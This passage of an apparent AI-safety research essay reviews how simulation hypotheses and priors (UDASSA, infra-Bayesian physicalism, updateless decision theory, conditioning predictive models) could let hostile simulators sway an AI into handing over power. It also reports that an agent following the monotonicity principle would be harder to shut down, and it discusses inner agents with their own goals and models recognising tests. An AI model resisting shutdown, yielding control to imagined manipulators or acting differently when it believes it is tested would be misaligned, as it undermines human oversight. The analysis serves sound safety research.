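The simulator hypotheses discussed so far need a lot of computation because they contain so much. But a simulation can need much less computation than the world it imitates, and a computation penalty might then favour it. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) propose an "Occam's razor for simulations" in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*. They argue that, of the many worlds that could produce a given observation, those that do so with the simplest or least computation should dominate. A computer game, for example, draws only the walls that the player can see. They conclude that simple simulations that need little computation and centre on one person should be among the most common.

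They compare this to ordinary life, where people see far more nuclear explosions on film than in person. The comparison is closer for an AI that receives only text, because a simulation of its surroundings would only have to compute the text.

Suppose a program computes only one observer's inputs. It is 400 bits long, like the plain hypothesis, but takes 2^45 steps instead of 2^60. In the variant of the speed prior, its total penalty is 445 bits, compared with 460 for the plain hypothesis, so it is 2^15, or about 33,000, times more probable.

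But this comparison leaves out whoever built the simulation. If the program also has to run a civilisation for 2^90 steps before the simulation begins, its total comes to 490 bits, which makes it about a billion times less probable than the plain hypothesis. So the penalty works against simulations that need little computation only if the designer counts the computation for everything in the hypothesis, including the simulators. If the designer counts only the computation of the machine that produces the AI's inputs, simulators become more probable as they find ways to run it with less computation.

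Penalising all the computation a hypothesis requires still leaves simulations that need little computation and that nobody built. Turchin and colleagues define a simulation as a world that provides the same observations with less computation than the observer expects, and they note that this doesn't require a simulator. An AI that believed it was in such a world would have no simulator to please, so it wouldn't be open to anthropic capture. However, it might conclude that the people it talks to exist only as words on a screen, which could be just as dangerous if its goals involve their welfare.

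Simulations of this sort, which need little computation, may take more bits to describe than the example assumes. An observer can look at a wall, return with a microscope, and compare the result with a photograph taken earlier. The program has to keep these observations consistent, and the rules for doing so might take many more bits than a simple law of physics. If the one-observer program took 420 bits to describe instead of 400, its total would be 465 bits, and the plain hypothesis would be 32 times more probable.

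Simulations that need little computation can also be more probable even if the prior does not favour them, because the same resources can run more of them. The computing power needed to run a world for 2^60 steps could run about 33,000 simulations of 2^45 steps each. Under SIA, an AI that might be in any of them would raise its credence that it is simulated to reflect their number.

To cancel this advantage, Turchin and colleagues consider weighting each mind by the energy its computation uses. They motivate this by imagining a computer sliced into two thinner ones, each running the same mind on half the energy. It would be strange if the slicing doubled the probability of being that mind. Under this rule, a simulation that used a millionth of a human brain's energy would get a millionth of the weight, but a billion such simulations would still outweigh one real brain by a thousand to one.

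This is the reverse of a computation penalty, since it gives more weight to minds that take more energy to run. It would stop simulators from gaining influence by making each simulation more energy-efficient, because the total weight of their simulations would depend only on the total energy used. But they could still gain influence by using more energy, and Turchin and colleagues suggest that an advanced AI might deliberately run wasteful simulations for this reason.

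## Charging each hypothesis for locating the agent in the world

A prior can also give less weight to hypotheses that need more bits to locate the agent in the world. The laws of physics describe a whole world without specifying which part of it is the agent, so a hypothesis that predicts the agent's observations must also specify that. If simulated copies of an AI take more bits to locate than the original does, the AI can believe that a huge number of copies exist and still think it probably isn't one of them.

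### Pointing to each copy

The best-known proposal that uses locating costs is UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution is the Solomonoff prior. The absolute self-selection assumption is a version of SSA in which an agent treats its present moment of experience as a random draw from all moments of experience. According to *UDASSA*, a wiki page on the theory's history, Wei Dai first proposed it on a mailing list and later abandoned it for a decision theory. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) explained it on the same list and presented it as his own view of what exists.

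In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney suspects that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts. The first part creates a universe in which the observers evolve, and the second picks out one observer. The weight of a copy is then roughly

2^(−(bits to describe its world + bits to locate it there)).

Each extra simulated copy adds to the total weight on being simulated. World B in the earlier example contains one real AI and 999 simulated ones. If all of them take the same number of bits to locate, an AI that knows it is in B should give 0.999 credence to being simulated. But if each simulated AI takes ten more bits to locate than the real one, it has 1/1,024 of the real one's weight. The 999 together have about 0.976 times the real one's weight, so the credence falls to 0.976 / 1.976, or about 0.49.

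If the AI doesn't know which world it is in, and A and B have their original priors of 0.9 and 0.1, its simulation credence depends on the extra bits as follows:

| Extra bits to locate each simulated AI | 999 simulated AIs in B | A million simulated AIs in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99999 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.09 |

With no extra bits, UDASSA agrees with SIA. Each extra bit cancels one doubling of the number of copies, so a simulator that can keep running more copies will eventually outweigh any fixed number of extra bits.

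Locating each copy may take more bits as the number of copies grows, though. Suppose all the copies are in one data centre, which is as easy to locate as the real AI. A program that picks out one copy has to locate the data centre and then specify the copy. The second step takes about ten extra bits for 999 copies and about 20 for a million, so the total weight of the copies hardly changes. The simulator could increase that weight more by spreading the copies over many places that are easy to locate, but the weights of all the places in a world can't add up to more than one (as long as no place's description is the beginning of another's). Even infinitely many copies therefore have a limited total weight, whereas SIA sets no limit.

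But a simulator can also try to make its copies easier to locate than the original. If putting a copy beside a landmark saves 20 bits in locating it, that copy gets about a million times the original's weight. One defender of UDASSA accepts that it has many odd consequences like this, but doubts that landmarks matter much, because even a supermassive black hole takes a lot of bits to describe. Christiano's simulators rely on a similar saving when they write their output where a short program is likely to read it. UDASSA doesn't remove this advantage, because it splits the Solomonoff prior's programs into two parts without changing their weights.

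It is also unclear why the length of a description should affect who an agent is likely to be. Imagine ten AIs with identical experiences, one of which takes ten fewer bits to locate than each of the others. Under UDASSA, each AI should be 99% sure that it is the easiest one to locate, and nine of them will be wrong. Using a different universal computer might also change which AI is easiest to locate.

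Critics have raised a related problem about a computer two atoms thick. A program could point to either layer, so a mind running on that computer seems to have twice the weight of one running on a single layer. One critic asked whether a simulated person should therefore be indifferent between moving to the thinner computer and a coin toss that might end the simulation. Another thought the shortest description might track the whole computer over time, so that losing a layer would make little difference. Neither could settle the matter, because nobody knows what the shortest description is. For the same reason, a designer can't check whether it takes ten more bits to locate simulated copies of an AI than to locate the original, or ten fewer.

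### Letting the AI refer to its own code

In a comment under *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Kosoy proposed a way to reduce the original's penalty for locating the agent. She divides the problem into two tiers. The designers first need to make the true hypothesis roughly as probable as the hypotheses about hostile simulators. They then need the AI to act sensibly while it is still unsure which hypothesis is true.

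For the first tier, she suggests letting hypotheses refer to the AI's own source code using only a few bits. The description "the place where this code runs" then becomes short, because the hypothesis doesn't have to contain the code. Writing out a million-byte program, for instance, takes eight million bits, far more than the few hundred bits allowed for a camera's position in the earlier examples. Kosoy adds that designers might let hypotheses use known physics for only a few bits as well.

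These invented numbers illustrate the effect of each change. Suppose our physics takes 200 bits to describe and the AI's camera takes another 200 to locate. Some simulators live in a universe with simpler physics, which takes 180 bits to describe, and write their output in a place that takes 150 bits to locate. Others live in a universe with the same physics as ours. Both groups have a one in 1,024 chance of choosing to copy our AI, which adds ten bits. The description "the place where this code runs" takes 20 bits.

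| Hypothesis | Ordinary prior | Own code at little cost | Own code and our physics at little cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our world, no simulators | 400 | 220 | 20 |
| Simulators with simpler physics | 340 | 210 | 210 |
| Simulators with our physics | 360 | 230 | 30 |

Under the ordinary prior, the hypothesis that simulators with simpler physics are producing the AI's observations is 60 bits ahead of the true hypothesis, so the AI is practically certain of it. If hypotheses can refer to the code in only a few bits, the lead falls to ten bits, or about 1,000 to one, all of which comes from the simulators' simpler physics. Letting hypotheses specify our physics in only a few bits as well removes that lead.

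The simulators with our physics benefit from both changes, because their machines also run the AI's code. Each copy they run gets about a thousandth of the true hypothesis's weight, so enough copies could make up the difference. Reducing the penalty for self-reference therefore helps the true hypothesis compete but doesn't identify which copy is the original. Reducing the penalty for physics also assumes that the designers know the right physics. If they give the AI a mistaken theory, they reduce the penalty for false hypotheses instead.

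### Hypotheses about a world that contains the agent

Kosoy later worked with Alexander Appel on a theory in which hypotheses don't need to locate the agent. Their 2021 mathematical post, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, starts from the problem of bridge rules. A bridge rule translates between physics and the agent's point of view, for example by stating which quantum fields correspond to which pixels on its camera. A cartesian agent, whose hypotheses are about its own actions and observations, needs a bridge rule in every physical hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel think this rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics.

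This helps simulators, because they can write their output in something as simple as electron spins, which needs only a short bridge rule. If that saves 100 bits, as Kosoy supposes on AXRP, their hypothesis gains a factor of 2^100 in prior probability over the true one.

Bridge rules also cause problems when there are no simulators. Suppose somebody throws a towel over the AI's camera and every pixel goes black. "Physics changes when all the pixels go black" is only slightly longer than the AI's existing hypothesis, because black pixels are easy to describe from its point of view. The AI might seriously consider that the towel has altered a constant of nature. A physicist would reject this, because a law of physics that depended on one particular camera would be extremely complicated.

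Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses describe the world from the outside instead. Each one is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and what programs output. For example, suppose an AI has started a program on a computer but hasn't looked at the screen. It doesn't know whether the program outputs 0 or 1, or which digit is on the screen, but it expects the two to match.

The "infra-Bayesian" part of the name refers to how the agent handles ignorance. An ordinary Bayesian agent has to assign a single probability to a coin landing heads, even if it knows nothing about the coin. An infra-Bayesian agent can keep a set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.2 to 0.7, and choose the action with the best result in the worst case. It would judge a bet on heads as though the probability of heads were 0.2, and a bet on tails as though the probability of tails were 0.3.

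### Finding out which programs a universe runs

An AI that thinks about the world from outside still has to connect its hypotheses to what it sees. Kosoy and Appel do this with a mathematical operation called the bridge transform, which takes a hypothesis and determines which programs run in the universe it describes. Roughly, a universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different.

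If a lamp is always red when a program outputs 0 and always green when it outputs 1, the universe must be running the program, since the lamp's colour reveals the program's output. If the lamp is equally likely to be red whether the program outputs 0 or 1, it gives no reason to think that the program is running.

There are also cases in between. Suppose the lamp is red with probability 0.8 if the output is 0 and 0.3 if the output is 1, and is otherwise green. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for red and 0.2 for green, or 0.5 in total. This shared probability could be independent of what the program does, so the chance that the program isn't running is at most 0.5.

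An AI that knows its own code can apply the same test to itself. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that the AI will see a red room, the AI asks whether the hypothesized universe would be different if the AI's code raised the left hand instead of the right when given a red room as input. If so, that universe runs the code on that input, and the hypothesis predicts a red room. The hypothesis doesn't need a rule about cameras or pixels, so simulators gain nothing by writing their output somewhere easy to describe.

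Kosoy and Appel think attacks would still be possible. But they expect that hypotheses about hostile simulators will no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one, and that designers could then defend the AI with consensus-based algorithms, which presumably act only when the leading hypotheses agree. In the table above, their approach would remove the advantage simulators get from needing fewer bits to locate the agent, but not the 20-bit advantage they get from simpler physics. The actual size of that second advantage is unknown.

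### What happens to the copies

In this theory, a universe either runs the AI's code on a particular history of observations or it doesn't, so 80 identical copies count the same as one. Kosoy argues on AXRP that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms might seem to be two copies, but it is much less clear how many copies run on one server that computes every byte twice to guard against errors.

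The 999 simulated AIs in world B therefore add nothing as long as their observations match the original's. If the simulator later shows them something different, B's universe runs the AI on two histories, and the AI has to consider both. A simulator can't increase its influence by repeating either history.

It might still gain influence through rewards. Kosoy and Appel give an example of a selfish agent, which cares only about its own observations, and in which the outcome for the best-off copy determines the loss. Suppose a simulator wants the AI to hand over power, and will show a simulated copy a perfect future if it does and a terrible one if it doesn't. The losses, on an invented scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), are:

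| | Original | Simulated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over power | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refuses | 0.2 | 1 |

World A contains only the original, so the loss is 0.5 for handing over power and 0.2 for refusing. In B, the best-off copy has a loss of 0 if the AI hands over power and 0.2 if it refuses. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the expected loss is 0.45 for handing over power and 0.2 for refusing, so the AI refuses. It would hand over power only if B's probability were above 0.6, however many copies the simulator ran.

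So the simulator still has some influence on a selfish AI, but how much depends on the probability of the simulator's world. Kosoy and Appel call their definition of selfishness "somewhat arbitrary", and they mention designing a goal that counts only the copies in base reality. The designers would then need a precise definition of base reality, as they would if they gave simulated worlds a prior of zero.

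The theory also restricts simulators in what memories they can give a copy. When the AI compares policies, it treats what its code does after a history of observations as under its control only if the universe has also run its code on every earlier part of that history. If a simulator starts a copy with invented memories that no copy has lived through, the AI treats that copy's behaviour as outside its control. Kosoy and Appel include this condition because an AI that had to allow for invented memories could never trust its own memory enough to learn. A simulator in a universe without the original would therefore have to run the copy from the beginning.

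### What they have proved

Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform exists and has sensible properties, such as that making a hypothesis more informative never makes the result less informative, and that applying the transform a second time adds nothing. They also translate ordinary cartesian problems into their framework and prove that a selfish agent gets the same expected loss as before. This result assumes, among other things, that the AI doesn't use its computer to simulate itself in situations that never happened, because a physicalist agent would count those simulations as its own experiences. The proofs cover only finite sets of states and programs.

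The claims about simulators are informal. Kosoy and Appel haven't defined a natural equivalent of the Solomonoff prior for their hypotheses, so nobody can calculate how much weight it would give simulators. They also haven't proved a regret bound, which would limit how much worse the AI does than if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. On AXRP, Kosoy said she expects simple bounds to hold when the AI can find out which universe it is in by experimenting without losing much. But a hostile simulator would try to stop it from finding out. Her conjecture that physicalist agents would agree with each other is also unproven.

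The theory has a strange consequence that Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. The bridge transform can show that a program is running but can't rule out that it is, because a more detailed description of the universe might always reveal the program. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore can't benefit from trying to stop a program from running. It can prefer one program to another, but it can't prefer a universe without a particular program to the same universe with it.

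For a selfish agent, this makes death the worst possible outcome and means that extra copies never do harm. Kosoy and Appel note that such an agent would be harder to shut down. The principle also conflicts with the common human view that some lives are so bad it would be better if they didn't exist. Kosoy and Appel argue that an AI with this flaw might still do nearly what its user wanted in most realistic situations, but say this needs more careful analysis.

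About a year after the post, Kosoy wrote that she hadn't made much progress on its open problems or found any new ones. She still considered the monotonicity principle the strongest objection, and every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. The post originally left quantum mechanics open because its hypotheses describe a universe with a definite state, but Kosoy and Appel later added a note that they had a solution, and a follow-up post on the subject appeared in February 2024.

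### Could an AI work this out for itself?

All these proposals assume that designers can choose the form of an AI's hypotheses. The commenter on Kosoy's review of Xu who doubted this also asked why designers would need to. Kosoy is a general-purpose reasoner who isn't persuaded by the simulators' story and has invented a theory that resists it. A capable AI could presumably invent such a theory too, or learn hers from her post.

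Kosoy's first answer was that simulators have less reason to target her than to target a powerful AI. She also thought a cartesian agent could learn physicalism. One of its hypotheses might itself be a physicalist agent, whose goal is to make accurate predictions so that the outer agent gives it more weight. She suggested people may do physics in a similar way. The inner agent has to be computationally simpler than the outer one, and the inefficiency of this arrangement might help explain why humanity took so long to develop science and resisted giving up the belief that it was at the centre of the universe.

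An AI may need a lot of evidence to get this far. Kosoy and Appel point out that a cartesian description of physicalism has to include the agent's own source code, so a highly intelligent cartesian agent would give physicalism a very low prior. For AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the Solomonoff prior, the description would be infinitely long, because no finite program can implement AIXI. On AXRP, Kosoy suggests that an AI with access to a computer might avoid this penalty if the computer could run a short version of the AI's code. She still sees some advantage in making the AI physicalist from the start.

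Kosoy's main worry about an AI that learns physicalism for itself is that the inner agent has its own goal. It might predict accurately while this increases its weight, then use its influence over the outer agent to pursue that goal, much as the simulators would. Kosoy expects two physicalists with the same goals to agree, but inner agents that arise in different AIs would have different goals. She thought this could cause serious misalignment, though she said she was still thinking it through and had no detailed examples. If she is right, an AI could correctly conclude that no simulator was deceiving it and still follow the predictions of an agent that its designers never meant to create.

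## Leaving the belief alone and discounting it in decisions

All the proposals so far try to keep an AI's credence that it is simulated low. The main alternative leaves the credence alone, however high it is, and relies on the AI to make good decisions anyway. An agent that maximises expected value multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so an unlikely situation can still determine its decision if the stakes there are high enough.

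Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.999 that it is simulated, and it is considering an act that gains 1 if it is simulated and loses 10,000 if it is real. The expected value is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10,000, or about −9, so the AI refuses, even though it is almost sure that the act would do some good. It would accept only if the possible loss were below 999. Influence weighting means giving a situation more weight in a decision because the agent's act matters more there.

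The break-even loss equals the odds that the AI is simulated, so it rises with the number of copies. At a credence of 0.999999, the break-even loss is 999,999, and the AI would accept the act it refused before. Influence weighting therefore protects an AI only while the loss at stake in base reality exceeds the break-even loss.

### How much more base reality matters

In Matolcsi's story of the oracle and the war, the humans asked for probabilities when they should have asked for expected values. If we use the earlier numbers, with a simulation credence of 0.99, and count the president's approval as worth 1 in a simulation and V in base reality, then going to war is worth 0.009 × V and giving in is worth 0.003 × V + 0.99. War is the better choice whenever V is above 165.

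Matolcsi thinks the true ratio is enormous, because in base reality the dispute decides who controls large parts of the universe, while people in a low-compute simulation of Earth control only what the simulators chose to give them. While writing about simulations, he thought he was probably in a short one that would end when he finished, perhaps with a message of thanks in the sky. By the same reasoning, he wouldn't accept a friend's offer to let him bet $100 that the message would appear, because his winnings would be worthless if the simulation was about to end.

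Some simulations might be very large, or their makers might offer rewards outside them. Matolcsi would let such offers influence him, and regards them as fair deals rather than manipulation. This seems reasonable if the simulators keep their promises, but it means influence weighting doesn't protect an AI from anyone it believes can reward it enough.

The stakes don't always favour base reality, either. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, compares trying to improve the far future with helping people and animals now. Long simulations are expensive, so he assumes that only a real civilisation has a far future to improve. Helping now also works in a short simulation, as long as it includes the people and animals in enough detail. He estimates the value of far-future work, relative to helping now, as

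T × D / (E/N + F).

T, which he puts at 10,000, is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of future experience. D is a discount of 1/1,000 for the difficulty of influencing the far future. E/N is the ratio of the experience on Earth in the near term to all the experience an average civilisation later creates, and may be below 10^(−30). F is the fraction of that later experience that occurs in simulations of planets about to colonise space.

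If F were zero, far-future work would be at least 10^31 times as valuable. With Tomasik's guess of one in a million for F, the advantage falls to about 10^7, though Tomasik says other plausible inputs could have reversed the result. An AI that automatically ignored its simulated copies would leave out a consideration that changes the answer by a factor of 10^24.

In Newcomb's problem, a simulated copy can have much more at stake than the real agent. A predictor puts $1,000 in a clear box, and puts $1 million in an opaque box only if it predicts that you will take the opaque box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what's already in them. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that perhaps you should believe you might be in a simulation the predictor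 is running to make its prediction. If you are, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put the $1 million in the real one.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that you are in the predictor's simulation, and you care about how much money the real person gets. Taking only the opaque box then has an expected value $499,500 higher than taking both (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000). An AI that used causal decision theory and gave simulations a prior of zero would take both boxes and, if the predictor was accurate, get only $1,000.

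### Choosing for every copy at once

An AI can also allow for its simulated copies without first deciding how likely it is to be one of them. An AI that follows updateless decision theory chooses the policy (a rule for turning observations into actions) that does best according to its prior beliefs. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki page, contrasts this with causal decision theory, which picks the best action according to the agent's posterior beliefs.

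Wei Dai first described the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In his design, an AI knows its own source code and has an input containing all its memories and sensory data. It treats each possible world as a program and finds every place where that program runs the AI's code on that input. It then works out what would follow from each possible output and gives the one with the best results overall. Real and simulated copies run the same code on the same input, so the AI makes one choice for all of them.

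Worlds A and B from the earlier example, with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, each contain one real AI, and B also contains 999 simulated ones. Suppose that an act gains 1 for each simulated AI and loses L for the real one. If every copy accepts, the expected value is

0.9 × (−L) + 0.1 × (999 − L) = 99.9 − L.

The updateless AI therefore refuses if L is above 99.9. An AI that used SIA and counted only the effects of its own copy's act would have the same threshold. Under SSA with the narrow reference class, the threshold would be only about 0.11. The updateless AI doesn't have to choose between SIA and SSA.

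The AI has to decide how benefits to different copies of itself add up. Matolcsi (2026) illustrates this in *Probabilities are not the right concept* with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. If she can bet money on heads every time she wakes, she should bet as though the probability of heads were 1/3, because she loses twice if the coin lands tails.

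Now suppose the prize is a piece of chocolate, and that eating it twice and forgetting is no better than eating it once. Beauty should be indifferent between getting chocolate on heads and having a separate 38% chance of it at each waking. The 38% depends on both the coin and how she values repeated experiences. For this reason, Matolcsi refuses to give a probability that he is simulated, and asks what decision depends on it. He says he mostly acts as if he were outside a simulation.

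A commenter on Matolcsi's earlier post pointed out that updateless decision theory still needs a prior over worlds. With a simulator program of 380 bits and a direct program of 400 bits, the simulators' world has about a million times the weight of the other. If the simulators' world contains one simulated AI, an updateless AI should still accept an act that gains 1 unit of utility there, unless the act loses more than about a million units in base reality.

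An AI might escape simulators' influence by refusing to respond to it. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggested that simulators would bother to run copies only of an agent that responds to them. An agent with a policy of never responding would then have little reason to expect simulated copies of itself. Another commenter replied that the agent needs a model of its situation before it can reason about this, and it gets that model from the same prior. The simulators' influence might just look to the agent like a prediction that most of its options will end terribly. I think refusal could work against simulators the AI has correctly identified, but it does little about a prior that already favours them.

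Dai also leaves two large problems open. One is how an AI should reason about mathematical facts it can't work out, including the consequences of its own output. The other is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Designers who can't write those preferences down will have to let the AI learn them.

### When the AI doesn't yet know what matters

In a comment under *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Kosoy says that an agent pursuing the right goals would do influence weighting automatically, so no one would have to define a measure of importance by hand. But she thinks this only moves the problem to how the AI learns its goals. In the earlier example, the superintelligence Mu attacked that learning process by simulating teachers who pretended to be human.

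Suppose that giving Mu control of base reality is worth −10,000 by human values and +10,000 by Mu's. If the AI is 99% confident that Mu's values are the right ones, and chooses for all its copies, giving Mu control has an expected value of +9,800. The AI recognises that base reality matters most, but this makes it more eager to give Mu control.

Designers might try to avoid this by fixing a measure of importance in advance. Taylor considers a prior that gives more weight to AIs whose decisions influence a large part of the universe. This would favour natural Earths over the aliens' zoo planets, since each natural Earth has more influence. But the designers would have to know which parts of the universe matter before the AI had learned anything about it. For example, if some regions suit human life better, AIs near those regions should get more weight.

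The aliens could exploit any mistake in the measure of importance. Suppose one natural Earth has an importance of a million and 1,000 zoos have an importance of 1 each. The natural Earth then gets 99.9% of the weight. But if the measure overvalues some barren region of space, the aliens can give each zoo control of part of it. If this raises each zoo's importance to a million as well, the natural Earth's share falls to one in 1,001, and the aliens have given up nothing of value. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right, and so was Christiano when they discussed it.

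### Learning only where the hypotheses agree

Kosoy's comment also offers a partial answer for an AI that learns goals by watching a teacher. The AI predicts what the teacher will do at each future time. It is confident about the times for which the true hypothesis and the simulators' hypotheses make the same prediction, and uncertain about the rest.

The hypotheses can't disagree all the time, because the simulators' hypotheses lose weight whenever the AI sees the teacher do something they didn't predict. Kosoy expects attackers to make their hypotheses diverge only late, so that a long period of watching won't expose them. She therefore proposes that the AI heavily discount the times when it is uncertain, and infer what the teacher is trying to achieve over the remaining times.

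For example, suppose every likely hypothesis predicts that a teacher will spend this week repairing a generator, but the hypotheses disagree about what she will do with the power next month. The AI can still learn that she wants a working generator by Friday and help her repair it. This is an instrumental goal, something she wants for the sake of a further aim, and the AI can learn it without knowing that aim.

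Someone replying to Kosoy compared this to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a learner gives no answer when unsure. They called the approach decent if designers are content to learn only instrumental goals and build up from them in stages. Kosoy agreed that the two were related, since her AI would also act cautiously when unsure of its goals.

The method works only if the true hypothesis has enough weight for the AI to notice that it disagrees with the simulators' hypotheses. If the simulators' hypotheses are 60 bits ahead, as in an earlier example, the AI is almost certain of their predictions throughout and sees no reason for caution. The method therefore depends on Kosoy's other proposal, to let hypotheses refer to the AI's own code in only a few bits.

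Limiting what the AI does during the periods of agreement also seems important. An action this week can have effects next month, so a goal that looks harmless until Friday could still lead the AI to do something irreversible. The AI must also keep several hypotheses to check whether they agree. In a discussion of a similar method, one participant objected that training a single neural network to behave cautiously gives no guarantee that the true model will influence its behavior. Another replied that comparing the network's results with the theoretical best would at least provide a lot of evidence.

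### Treating simulation as a fixed fact

An AI that only makes predictions, such as Matolcsi's oracle, has no stakes to weigh. It reports what it expects to observe and has no reason to care more about base reality than about simulations. A commenter on his post suggested giving an oracle the goal of accurately answering its makers in the base universe, so that it would not care how well it did in simulations.

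*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* builds a similar idea into the definition of a perfect predictor. The author asks whether every model that performed optimally on a prediction task would be safe. One reason to doubt this is that ideal prediction seems to require a universal prior, which may favour simulators. The author replies that an optimal model has the lowest possible loss on all the data it actually encounters. Simulators can exploit a model only by making some of its predictions worse, so an exploited model would not be optimal.

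Under this definition, whether the AI is simulated is a fixed fact about its environment that an optimal model is expected to know. If Matolcsi's oracle is in base reality, where the president would approve of a war with probability 0.9, its answer of 0.009 is a bad prediction.

The definition is harder to apply to a language model such as GPT-3, which might receive prompts unlike anything in its training text. The author suggests starting from some moment in the past, considering every history that quantum randomness could have produced from there, and keeping only those in which somebody trained a model with GPT-3's design on the same data in 2020. The text that the researchers in those histories held back from training provides the correct answers. Without the date, the definition would also include worlds where humanity's descendants simulate their ancestors.

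A commenter objected that an AI can't tell whether it is simulated, so the only way to satisfy the definition in base reality is to assume that it isn't. The commenter said such an AI seemed defective, and that designers shouldn't make an AI assume things the designers themselves think might be false. The author answered that the definition describes unrealistically good prediction and is useful mainly for separating two problems. The first is to find a task that would be safe if a model did it perfectly, and the second is to find a training process that produces a model close enough to perfect.

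The definition doesn't solve the second problem, because simulators can still wait until people are using the model before they mislead it. A commenter on *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* also argued that "prediction" isn't a well-defined target until the designers choose a prior, which would bring back the original difficulty.

The author's reply to the worry about assuming falsehoods assumes unlimited data. Even with unlimited data, an AI might never distinguish base reality from a perfect copy, but it would eventually detect any interference by simulators. Real training data is finite, though, and may contain no trace of such interference.

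## Language models that suspect their surroundings are simulated

An AI's credence that it is simulated also limits what people can safely ask it to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers using a large language model purely as a predictor. People give the model the start of a document, and it predicts the rest by working out what sort of world would contain that document. To get new research, for example, they might give it the title page of a paper that solves an important open problem and let it predict the contents.

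The text supplied to a language model is a condition that the model has to assume. If the condition is very unlikely in the ordinary world, the model may favor a stranger explanation. For instance, a lucky result from a random number generator may suggest a simulation, because a simulator could easily arrange it. A model that infers its data come from a simulation may then predict what the simulators would do next, such as suddenly altering the world.

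Suppose a model's credence that it is simulated is 0.001, and the condition has a probability of 0.1 in a simulation and 0.00001 in base reality. Multiplying the credence in each possibility by the condition's probability there gives 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 for a simulation and about 0.00001 for base reality. Once the model assumes the condition, its credence that it is simulated rises to about 0.91. The table shows the result for other starting credences and for other conditions that also have a probability of 0.1 in a simulation.

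| Starting credence | Condition with probability 0.001 in base reality | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| One in a million | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| One in a billion | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

Each thousandfold cut in the starting credence lets people use conditions that are a thousand times less likely, at the same risk.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar limit, set by the chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists and is writing the text. Designers could lower that chance by training the model only on data from an earlier time, when such an AI was less likely to exist. They can't do the same for the chance of a simulation, because anything they ask the model to assume could also be true in one.

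### Keeping the condition believable

The simplest remedy is to ask only for likely things, but this makes the model less useful. People could also split a large request into smaller ones, so that each assumes fewer unlikely conditions. Assuming a condition that has a probability of 0.1 in base reality can raise the odds of a simulation at most tenfold, so a 0.001 probability of being in a simulation would rise to no more than about 0.01. Assuming five such conditions together could raise the odds as much as 100,000-fold if they are independent in base reality.

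Hubinger and colleagues suggest splitting requests in this way to avoid predicting a hostile superintelligence. But the predictions can't build on one another, because feeding one result into the next request would combine their improbabilities again. That rules out a lot of research in which each step depends on the last.

A more basic remedy is for the model to assume that its data reach it through a particular physical process, such as a company collecting web pages that people have posted. Hubinger and colleagues call this process the model's "camera". If the model assumes the right camera, it never predicts what simulators would show it, because their data would come through a different one. A model might instead consider every process that could have produced the same data, as Solomonoff induction does.

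Hubinger and colleagues would prefer the first kind of model, but nobody knows how to ensure that training produces it. They hope that a model might never represent the simulation hypothesis, since it doesn't need the hypothesis to do well in training. But a model that learns a very general method of searching for explanations would find it. A model might also evaluate the hypothesis and reject it, on a principle such as never giving in to blackmail. Hubinger and colleagues think this would probably require something more like an agent, which they were trying to avoid by using a predictor. They conclude that designers will probably need tools for examining a model's internal representations.

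The people in a model's predictions might also suspect that they are simulated. Suppose someone runs a company by having a model continue an interview with Bill Gates. The predicted Gates might notice that all the questions concern decisions at one company, and conclude that he is in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't clear how he would react.

### Recognising a test

A more ordinary explanation for a strange document is that somebody wrote it to see how the model would respond. Evaluation awareness is a language model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested.

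A developer testing an AI is very different from a distant simulator running a copy of it. Developers live in the same physical world as the model's users, and they usually run tests to find out how the model behaves, rather than to influence another copy of it. Many tests don't simulate a world and may only ask a list of exam questions. A model's belief that it is being tested is often true, so a prior of zero on being tested would make it wrong about many of its conversations.

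A model's belief that it is being tested can have similar effects to a belief that it is simulated, because in both cases the model may think its actions have no ordinary consequences. Tests are much easier to study, since developers know which conversations were tests and can compare the model's belief with the truth.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. They showed each model the transcripts and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange was part of a real workflow or an assessment. They scored each transcript by the fraction of answers that pointed to a test.

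They then calculated AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best.

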